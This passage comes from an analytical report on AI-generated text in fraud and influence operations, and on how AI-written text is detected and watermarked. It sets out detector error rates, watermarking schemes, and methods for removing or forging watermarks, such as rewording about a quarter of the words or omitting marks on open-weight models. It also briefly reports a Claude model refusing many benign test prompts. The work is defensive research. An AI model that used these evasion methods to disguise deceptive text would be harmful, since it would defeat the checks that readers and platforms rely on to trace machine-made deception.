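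OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles on the site were real academic work published under the wrong names. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of a professor of food science. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

The institute's false authority came from real scholars' names and prose, and copying an article and changing the byline doesn't require a text generator. The banned accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute. Most of these posts reached few people, although the institute's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

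### Fluency, translation or distribution

A model's generic phishing emails did no better than a person's, which suggests that better prose is not the main cause of harm. Fluency matters most to criminals who previously could not write well in the victim's language. The two Cambodian frauds support this. In both, ChatGPT translated for people who did not share a language, which let scammers keep up a conversation with a victim and let managers supervise workers they could not otherwise have understood.

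Date Bait's distribution limited its number of victims. OpenAI thought paid advertisements were a key driver of the scam's success, and a better chatbot would not have helped if nobody had seen them. This only partly supports the sceptics, because email fraudsters can already reach many people easily. Finding out enough about each target to write something relevant used to take a lot of work. The German trial automated that work, which raised the click rate. For frauds that begin with an advertisement and continue for weeks, the work saved on translation and conversation probably matters more.

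### Checking identity instead of prose

A machine-written email isn't necessarily an impersonation, so a bank's customer needs to know whether the bank sent it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The wording of the emails in the German trial did little to help detect them, and the university's commercial filters flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues had more success when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether an email was suspicious, without asking who had written it. The model, which could also see the sender's address, caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a model that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

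Other defences are designed on the assumption that some people will always be fooled. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and limits on what any one account can reach. With these measures, a stolen password does much less damage, however convincing the email was. They don't protect a victim of Date Bait, who knowingly sends his own money. For that kind of fraud, the useful checks are on whoever buys the advertisement and whoever receives the payment.

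Public consultations are harder to protect because they are supposed to be open to everybody. The only obstacle Weiss met was that the website began to block his computer after 897 comments, apparently because so many had come from one internet address. He submitted the rest from other addresses. He suggested adding puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs, though he expected programs to catch up. He also suggested sending a code to each commenter's email address or phone. Wisconsin Watch (2023) reports that the agency said it had added safeguards after his study but would not discuss them.

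A code proves that somebody controls a phone, but not that they live in Idaho or have only one phone. Requiring one would also end anonymous comments, and some people have good reasons to criticise a government programme anonymously. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators give less weight to the volume of mail and more to district polls and town meetings. This is probably the sounder remedy, because people have little reason to forge letters if agencies and legislators don't count them as votes. But it disadvantages people who can't attend a meeting and whom no pollster calls, since a letter used to be their way of being heard.

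## How well detectors recognise machine-written text

Zellers's argument for publishing generators depends on detectors that work on real text and rarely flag human writing. In 2019, Grover recognised its own articles with 92 per cent accuracy and OpenAI's detector did about as well on GPT-2, but each had trained on thousands of examples from the generator it was tested on. By 2026, the best commercial detectors caught nearly all ordinary text from leading models and flagged almost no human writing, but they did worse when a model imitated a particular author. Researchers disagree about how a detector should classify text that a person drafted and a machine reworded.

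### Measuring how predictable a text is

Statistical detectors run a text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts each word, since generators pick likely words more often than people do.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that shows readers how predictable each word in a text is. The tool finds each word's rank among the predictions of the smallest GPT-2 model. It colours the ten most likely words green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and everything else purple. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow. In a comparison of 300 texts, people used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generators did.

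Gehrmann and colleagues then gave 35 students 90 seconds to judge each text. The students were right 54 per cent of the time without the colours and 72 per cent with them. Three in five of the texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have been right 60 per cent of the time.

DetectGPT, published in 2023, alters a passage slightly and checks whether the altered version is less probable. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran the same comparison with small models. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that such tests work best with the model that wrote the text, which outsiders seldom have when that model is hosted.

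Binoculars, a later test, addresses a different weakness. An unusual subject makes any text look unpredictable, even if a machine wrote it. To correct for this, Binoculars uses two related language models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model, then divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine-written text.

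Whether machine text is more or less predictable than human writing depends on the generator. Text sampled freely from Grover was less predictable, but chatbots' text is more predictable. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that tests built on the older assumption that machine text is less predictable ranked human and machine answers the wrong way round. After they reversed the scores, a random machine answer ranked above a random human one about 91 per cent of the time.

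### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and machine text, so nobody has to decide in advance which clues matter. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector worked this way, and so do Pangram, a commercial detector, and Originality.ai. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Pangram's makers report that they repeatedly look for human texts it wrongly flags and train it on them. GPTZero relies on how surprising a text's words are and how much that varies across the text.

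A classifier's results are hard to challenge. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called its detector a black box because nobody can trace how it classifies a text. Someone whose essay it flags therefore has no explanation to rebut.

Detectors can fail on unfamiliar text. Schuster and colleagues tested Grover's detector on articles by GPT-2, which it had not trained on, and it scored 90 per cent. It scored 51 per cent when a machine had written only the last fifth of each article, and most of the mixed articles passed as human. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on articles that ended in a machine-written sentence, but only after training on examples of them.

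Baidya and colleagues found the same weakness in newer classifiers. They trained five on answers from people and from either ChatGPT or a smaller model, Mistral-7B, after matching the lengths of human and machine answers so that the classifiers could not rely on length. All five were nearly perfect on new answers from the collection they were trained on, and all did worse on the other collection. No detector in the study performed well when both the subject and the generator were new. On text similar to their training data, trained classifiers worked better than asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote an answer.

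### Two ways to be wrong

Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag it. The results depend on two error rates:

false-positive rate = human texts flagged / all human texts

false-negative rate = machine texts not flagged / all machine texts

Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text lowers the false-positive rate but misses more machine-written text. A teacher who might accuse a student needs a very low false-positive rate, while an investigator who is only looking for leads can accept a higher one.

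Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mireshghallah and colleagues used this measure. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless to a teacher if the few human texts it gets wrong are among those it rates most likely to be machine-written.

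### Commercial detectors on ordinary machine text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. It also tested them on matching passages written by four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

With the best threshold for each genre, Pangram flagged less than 1 per cent of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 per cent of the passages from any model. GPTZero and Originality.ai flagged at most 2.4 per cent of human passages and missed at most 7 per cent of machine-written ones. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested the detectors on.

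The fourth detector was an open RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2's output. The share of human passages it wrongly flagged ranged from 31 per cent for Amazon reviews to 78 per cent for news. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95 per cent of all human passages. These errors are odd, because a new generator can make a detector miss more machine text but can't change how a fixed detector scores old human writing. The choice of human texts, or the way the researchers ran the detector, may partly explain them. Open detectors also go out of date unless somebody keeps retraining them, and this one could hardly tell human writing from the newer models' output, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.78.

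Jabarian and Imas also suggest a fairer way to compare detectors. The user sets a cap on false positives, then measures how much machine text each detector misses when its threshold is set to stay within that cap. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Detector | Missed with false positives capped at 0.5% | Missed with false positives capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
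| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–3% |
| Open RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero missed 100 per cent of the machine text under the stricter cap on false positives. It scored about 0.7 per cent of the human passages as high as machine text, so the only threshold that met the cap flagged nothing.

Social media posts are often much shorter than these passages. On texts under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate rose to 2.5 per cent in the worst genre. Pangram still missed few machine texts in most groups, but it missed 22 per cent of one model's short news items, and GPTZero missed 44 per cent of them. That group contained only about nine texts. Originality.ai rejected some short texts altogether.

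In June 2026, Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 99 passages from plain requests, such as for a short story about a lost dog, and 99 more imitating an author whose work they had seen.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
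|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

False-positive rates depend heavily on whose writing is in the sample. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, a rate of 10 per cent for that genre, but in Jabarian and Imas's test it had flagged only 0.25 per cent of excerpts from old novels. The two tests used different thresholds and different fiction. The old novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free and widely copied online library, so a detector's makers could easily have used them as training examples of human writing. If they did, the test was easier than detection in actual use.

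### Imitation, evasion and rewording

On average, the three detectors missed about 13 per cent of the imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss, since a machine had written every word. Counting these verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10 to 6 per cent and GPTZero's from 11 to 9 per cent.

People can escape detection much more often by deliberately altering the text, and a detector that copes with one kind of alteration can fail against another. When Jabarian and Imas tested one kind, Pangram missed at most 5 per cent of any group of passages, while GPTZero missed between a quarter and three-quarters. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tried another kind in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, and both detectors missed at least 96 per cent.

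Honest writers may do the reverse and have a machine reword their own draft. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a test to separate these cases. They had four fairly small open-weight models write new texts to match 1,800 human texts, reword the human texts, and reword their own output. With each detector's false-positive rate set at 1 per cent, the two best detectors were Binoculars and FastDetectGPT, a descendant of DetectGPT.

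| Text | Caught by FastDetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91% | 94% |
| Written by a model, then reworded by it | 78% | 83% |
| Written by a person, then reworded by a model | 31% | 15% |

A model chose the final wording of the text in both of the last two rows, but the detectors caught far more of the text when a model had also written the first draft. Human text apparently keeps some of its unpredictability when a model rewords it. Perrone and Romano caution that the models may also have changed one kind of text more than the other.

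Commercial detectors are more sensitive to rewording. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the reworded abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. The rewording went beyond fixing grammar, because they told the model to make at least some changes and to make the prose sound more human, though they call this light editing.

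Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15. Of the originals from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 15 per cent and GPTZero 9 per cent. Nobody knows how many of those scientists had used AI, so these may be correct detections, false ones or a mixture. Pangram flagged 2 per cent of the later abstracts in chemistry and 27 per cent in theology. It flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier period, so theologians' usual style is unlikely to fully explain the higher rate.

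Perrone and Romano count reworded human text that escapes a detector as a miss, while Karr and colleagues mostly count the same kind of text as a false accusation when a detector flags it. Both choices are reasonable because the first team asks whether a machine touched the wording and the second asks whether the author did the work, but a single score can't measure both. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, authors who had openly reworded their own abstracts would have been at far greater risk of punishment than people who had disguised machine-written ones. Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and suggest looking at drafts and asking authors to explain their work.

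### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time gives mostly false alarms when machine text is rare. If a share b of posts is machine-written, and the detector has false-negative rate m and false-positive rate f, then

share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a platform checks a million posts. An influence operation generated 10,000 of them (1 per cent) and people wrote the rest. If the detector misses 13 per cent of the operation's posts, as in the imitation test, it catches 8,700. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

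| False-positive rate | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 64% |
| 2.5% | 24,750 | 26% |
| 3.8% | 37,620 | 19% |

The detector catches the same 8,700 posts in every row. At a false-positive rate of 3.8 per cent, the figure for Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test, four in five flags are mistakes.

Zero false flags among 495 passages does not rule out the rate in the second row, because it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. That limit may be somewhat higher here, since five passages came from each author and passages by one person tend to be alike. Pangram's results on Jabarian and Imas's larger sample suggest a rate nearer the first row for long passages. For very short posts, its rate in the worst genre matches the third row.

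The defender also pays to check every post. At the prices Jabarian and Imas list for texts under 50 words, running a million posts through Pangram would cost about $1,600, or 18 cents for each of the operation's posts it caught. In the earlier example based on Musser's formula, an operator with automatic grading could produce a post for 1.3 cents. A large platform could presumably negotiate a lower price or build its own detector, but it would still have to check 100 posts for every one the operation wrote.

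### A theoretical limit

Detectors rely on differences between human and machine text, which better generators might remove. Sadasivan and colleagues calculated how much this would matter using the total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here, TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the machine does. It ranges from 0, when the two write every text with the same probability, to 1, when they never write the same text.

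Imagine, for example, that the only possible texts are three answers to a survey question:

| Answer | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 60% |
| No | 30% | 30% |
| Maybe | 20% | 10% |

The machine and people differ by 10, 0 and 10 percentage points in how often they give each of the three answers. Half the sum of these differences is 10 points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. A detector that flags every "yes" catches 60 per cent of the machine's answers and wrongly flags 50 per cent of people's. No detector can widen the gap between those two percentages beyond 10 points.

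The same holds for texts of any length. The share of machine texts that a detector catches can never exceed its false-positive rate plus the TV. Applying this limit at every possible false-positive rate gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, even the best possible detector would catch no more than 10.5 per cent of machine texts. Catching 90 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would require a TV of at least 0.89.

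The theorem is sound, but it makes detection hopeless only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the TV shrinks as generators improve, and they admit that this is hard to check because there are too many possible texts to measure their probabilities. In one experiment, they used an artificial language with three-word sentences, for which they could calculate the TV exactly, and found that it was smaller for larger networks. In another, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. However, this replacement discards most of what a detector could use, so the TV between the original texts may have been much larger.

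The tests of 2026 suggest that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is still large. The share of machine texts a detector catches, minus its false-positive rate, can't exceed the TV, so a good detector sets a minimum for it. Pangram caught all 297 of the plain AI passages and flagged no human ones, which implies a TV close to 1 for passages of that kind and length. Even for the imitations, the difference between the two rates was about 0.9. The models were far more capable than GPT-2, so greater capability has not made ordinary machine text indistinguishable from human writing. One likely reason is that post-training for helpful answers makes chatbots write less like people. A developer who trained a model purely to match human writing might get a much lower TV.

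### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can read all the account's posts. Small differences between human and machine writing that prove nothing in one post add up over many posts.

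In the survey example, suppose the same source gives 100 answers. A person says "yes" about 50 times and the machine about 60 times. A detector that flags any source with more than 55 "yes" answers is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, whether the source is a person or a machine. With 400 answers and a cut-off of 220, it is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, although the total variation distance (TV) for a single answer is still 0.1.

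Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − A))

Halving the total variation distance between human and machine text quadruples the number of samples a detector needs. As long as people and machines don't write identically, some number of samples is enough to tell them apart. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged texts in pairs from the same source. In another, deliberate rewording lowered detection by about 15 per cent, but longer texts were still easier to classify.

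For accounts that post a lot, this answers the claim that detection is impossible. It doesn't help a teacher with one essay or an official with one letter from each supposed citizen. An investigator can pool posts from different accounts only after finding some other reason to think one operator runs them all.

The simplest form of the proof also assumes that the samples are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to related samples, which require a larger number. A detector's mistakes can also be related. With a false-positive rate of 3.8 per cent and independent errors, the chance of wrongly flagging at least half of a person's 20 posts would be less than one in a billion. But if the detector flags someone because of a stylistic habit, it will probably flag most of that person's posts, and checking more of them will make the wrong result look more certain.

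### Detecting machines and detecting lies

All these tests measure how well detectors recognise machine-written text. Grover's detector did far worse when Schuster and colleagues used it to look for false statements. They also point out that liars tend to stay close to the truth. The longest-lasting Wikipedia hoax article known at the time contained many slightly altered facts. When the researchers reversed two statements in each article, human readers recognised only 59 per cent of the altered articles, even with every "not" and "no" highlighted.

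Honest use of text generators has since strengthened this objection. If honest users had generated another 200,000 of the million posts with a chatbot, a detector that caught 99 per cent of these and had a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would flag about 211,000 posts, of which the operation wrote 8,700, or 4 per cent. A perfect detector would do little better, since the operation would have written only 10,000 of the 210,000 flagged posts. The errors measured by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas therefore barely matter in this case, and a better detector won't help the platform find the operation.

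A classifier with enough examples of a known deceiver's writing can learn to recognise the source, as Schuster and colleagues note, but not if honest writers use the same generator. This method might once have helped, but honest writers and deceivers are now likely to share a generator.

Schuster and colleagues recommend checking claims against other sources and using evidence from outside the text, such as which accounts spread a story and how it travels. Automatic fact-checking was weak when they wrote, and evidence of how a story spreads is available only after people have begun to share it. But both methods can expose false stories written by people, which a detector of machine text would correctly label as human-written.

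## Watermarks and records of origin

A developer can watermark text as the model writes it by building a statistical pattern into the choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can test for it instead of inferring from style whether a machine wrote the text.

A watermark avoids the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues found for ordinary detectors, because someone with the key can still tell marked text from human writing, even if nobody else can. The key holder can also calculate how often human writing would show the watermark's pattern by chance, instead of estimating it from samples.

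### Counting green words

The scheme in Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, adds four steps each time the generator picks a word:

1. The program combines a secret key with the previous word to produce a starting number.
2. From that number, it randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and previous word always give the same split.
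3. It raises the scores of all the green words by a fixed amount.
4. It draws the next word from the adjusted probabilities.

The split changes from word to word, so no fixed set of favoured words reveals the mark. At a typical setting, the third step multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by about 7.4. This affects the choice much more when several words are plausible than when one is almost certain. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before this step, the program picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. But "Obama" is almost certain after "Barack". If its probability was 99 per cent and it is red, the program still picks it at least 93 per cent of the time.

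To test a text, the key holder recreates the split at each word and counts the green words, without needing the model. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a human writer will use green words about that often by accident. For G green words in a text of T words, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's count of green words exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 140 of a text's 200 words are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is about 5.7. About one in 130 million human texts would score that high.

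A 50-word post with the same proportion has 35 green words where chance would give 25. The standard deviation is 3.5, so z is only 2.8. A platform that flagged posts with that score or higher would wrongly flag about one human post in 300, or more than 3,000 in every million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which human text exceeds about three times in 100,000, but the 50-word post would then go undetected.

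With half the vocabulary green, the length needed to reach a score of 4 depends on how strongly the generator favours green words.

| Share of words that are green | Words needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 100% | 16 |

A developer can make short posts easier to detect by favouring green words more heavily, but this may make the writing worse. In the researchers' own test, 200-token passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the passages. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, such as text the model had memorised.

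Pooling an account's posts helps here, as it does with ordinary detectors. Ten posts that each have 35 green words out of 50 make 350 out of 500, which gives a z of 8.9. The investigator should count each repeated phrase only once, since a person who often writes "Barack Obama" would otherwise score too high if "Obama" is green after "Barack".

### SynthID-Text

Favouring green words slightly changes what the model is likely to write. Other schemes change only the source of the randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google DeepMind published the most widely used version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024.

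*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the watermark works. The program draws several candidates for the next word, gives each a score computed from the key and the preceding words, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the program draws two candidates. Half the time it draws one of each and the higher-scoring word wins, so that word comes up 75 per cent of the time overall. The other word may score higher after different preceding words, so each still appears about half the time across many texts. More rounds make the watermark stronger. To check for it, a detector averages the scores of the words in a text.

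Google tested SynthID-Text in a live trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked text, and in a separate study, raters comparing answers side by side saw no difference in quality. A trial that large would have detected even a small loss of quality, but Google ran it and published only the totals. The trial did not test whether the watermark helps anyone catch people who use generated text to deceive.

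Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered the correctness of code by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. But the detector did hardly better than guessing on code, because a model has so little choice of words when writing it.

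### Who marks text in late 2026

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that all its new models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions in protest. A program advertised as removing the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, including several released before August. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

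OpenAI held out longer. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year but was divided over releasing it. Nemecek and colleagues list the reasons OpenAI gave at the time. People could remove the mark, and at ChatGPT's scale even a low false-positive rate would mean many wrongly flagged texts. Detection would also most affect people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked.

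On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would mark text after all. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents this as a response to European law and still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union within weeks. Business customers anywhere could turn marking on, but text outside the EU would stay unmarked by default. The influence operations and frauds that OpenAI has exposed came mostly from Russia, China, Iran and Cambodia, so this policy would probably have left their text unmarked.

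OpenAI's method, textGrain, gives up some detectability for more varied output. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so a user who repeats a request may keep getting the same answer. A textGrain model leaves part of each choice to chance, which makes the mark harder to detect, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). With a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 per cent of those twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics passages.

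In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram, a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks, caught almost all ordinary machine text at the same false-positive rate. The watermark was tested on different passages, so the comparison is rough, but a good commercial detector currently seems to catch more unedited machine text than OpenAI's watermark does. However, the watermark will still work if chatbots come to write exactly like people, and a positive result also points to a particular company's model.

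Better designs may close some of the gap. On 2 December 2026 the French developer Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes a scheme that detected 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token passages at a false-positive target of 0.1 per cent. In Mistral's own tests, the scheme beat SynthID-Text and textGrain.

### What outsiders can check

Each company's key can detect only that company's watermark. A platform that wanted to find all watermarked text would have to run every post through every provider's detector, and the false positives would add up. Ten detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, would together flag nearly 10 per cent of human-written posts if their errors were independent.

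Few people can run any of these detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector privately to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, and OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI said it kept its tool off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested whether someone without the key can at least tell that a model marks its text. The test has a model repeat a sentence and then choose one of four fruits, many times. If a key influences the model's choices, changing the words just before the choice should push it towards different fruits in a consistent pattern. The test detected the watermark on a small open model with SynthID-Text, but ten versions of it found nothing on a Claude model that Anthropic says is marked.

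The test may have checked word choices that were not watermarked. SynthID-Text does not watermark a word choice when the words just before it have already appeared, to avoid repeating the same bias. If a company's software also counts words in the user's prompt as having appeared, a model that copies a sentence from the prompt will choose the next word without the watermark. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen on the open model but could not tell whether it happens on Claude.

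A redesigned test did find a shift on the marked Claude model and none on two models that Anthropic had not yet marked. However, the marked model refused 44 per cent of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic marked the other two models, one of them developed a similar shift. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it from prompts alone, and they can't measure how well the real detector works on edited text.

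### Searchable and signed records

A provider could store everything its model generates instead of watermarking it. Somebody who received a suspicious letter would submit it, and the provider would search for a stored text with similar wording or meaning. A search by meaning could find a match even if the letter had been reworded enough to destroy a watermark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes that companies let search engines index the outputs of their free models. It calls this provenance "fuzzy" because a match will not always exist.

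An archive of a chatbot's answers raises privacy concerns because the answers reveal what people asked about their health, work or marriages. A provider could keep the archive closed and report only whether it found a match, but it would still have to store the conversations. Short texts can also produce false matches, since the more outputs an archive holds, the more likely an ordinary sentence by a human writer is to resemble one of them.

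Signed records let an honest publisher prove that a text is its own. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one letter makes the check fail. C2PA, an industry standard used mostly for images, attaches signed information about a file's origin and history. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy this information. Text loses it even more easily, because copying a paragraph into a message leaves the file's record behind.

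A signature is useful against impersonation of a known institution, though it doesn't show whether a machine wrote the text or whether the text is true. If a bank signed every message and its customers expected this, an unsigned message would be a warning, however well written. Signatures do much less against invented people. The Iranian operatives could have created a key for each of their seven reporters, and the signatures would have shown only that someone with the same key had signed every article under a given name.

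### Removing, forging and omitting marks

Light editing usually leaves some of a watermark in place, while a complete rewrite or a translation by another program can remove it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which every token was green. Someone who knew the scheme and changed 200 tokens could turn up to 400 red, because each token also determines how the vocabulary is split into green and red for the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give a z-score of 6.3, high enough to detect the watermark. They concluded that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of it.

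That example assumes the strongest possible mark. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain on 400-token passages, replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview with the method's first author). Even so, watermarks could catch careless operators. DC Weekly's staff left notes from the generator in their published articles, so they are unlikely to have rewritten a quarter of each one.

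A watermark can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. An essay that Claude only proofread may have no detectable watermark, because Claude chose so few of the words. A positive result therefore shows that a model probably worked on the text, but not who came up with the ideas.

Watermarks can be forged as well as removed. Someone who learned enough of a secret pattern could write text that appears to come from a company's model, perhaps to discredit a real document as machine-made. A study for the European Commission (2026) on ways of marking text includes resistance to forgery in its definition of a reliable technique, and calls existing techniques promising.

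The kinds of watermark that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use are added as the model selects each word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Desyatirikov cites research that trains a model to produce the watermark pattern itself, which builds the watermark into the weights. This would make it harder to leave out, but anyone who has the weights could try to remove it through further training.

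### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Because the provider is responsible for marking the outputs, the requirement does not depend on the user's honesty.

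Legislators changed the timetable shortly before the duty took effect. The European Commission had proposed to give existing systems until 2 February 2027, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. The final amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, and it allowed less time. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates:

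| When the system came onto the EU market | Must mark its output from |
|---|---|
| On or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Both dates have passed. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

The Commission published a code of practice on how to comply in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Under the code, watermarking is one accepted way to mark text, and signatories commit to providing a means of detection. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance with the Act (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

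A separate part of Article 50 requires visible labels on machine-written text about matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) notes that this covers only text with no human review or editorial control. A newspaper whose editors check a machine-written report need not label it. Whoever publishes the text is responsible for labelling it, and a covert propagandist has no reason to comply.

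California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules. CREATe calls the two laws very similar, but they differ on text. The version that California's legislature passed in 2024 required marking only for images, video and audio.

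## Whether open release has helped defenders more than attackers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, remove the refusals and use the model unmonitored by a provider. Researchers can use the same download to build a detector or repeat an experiment. Zellers argued in 2019 that open release would help defenders more than attackers, and Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, reached a similar view that year. Socher had at first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, saying such models were not dangerous, but when his own team published one, he said that they did carry dangers and that this was a reason for openness.

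### When publishing knowledge favours defence

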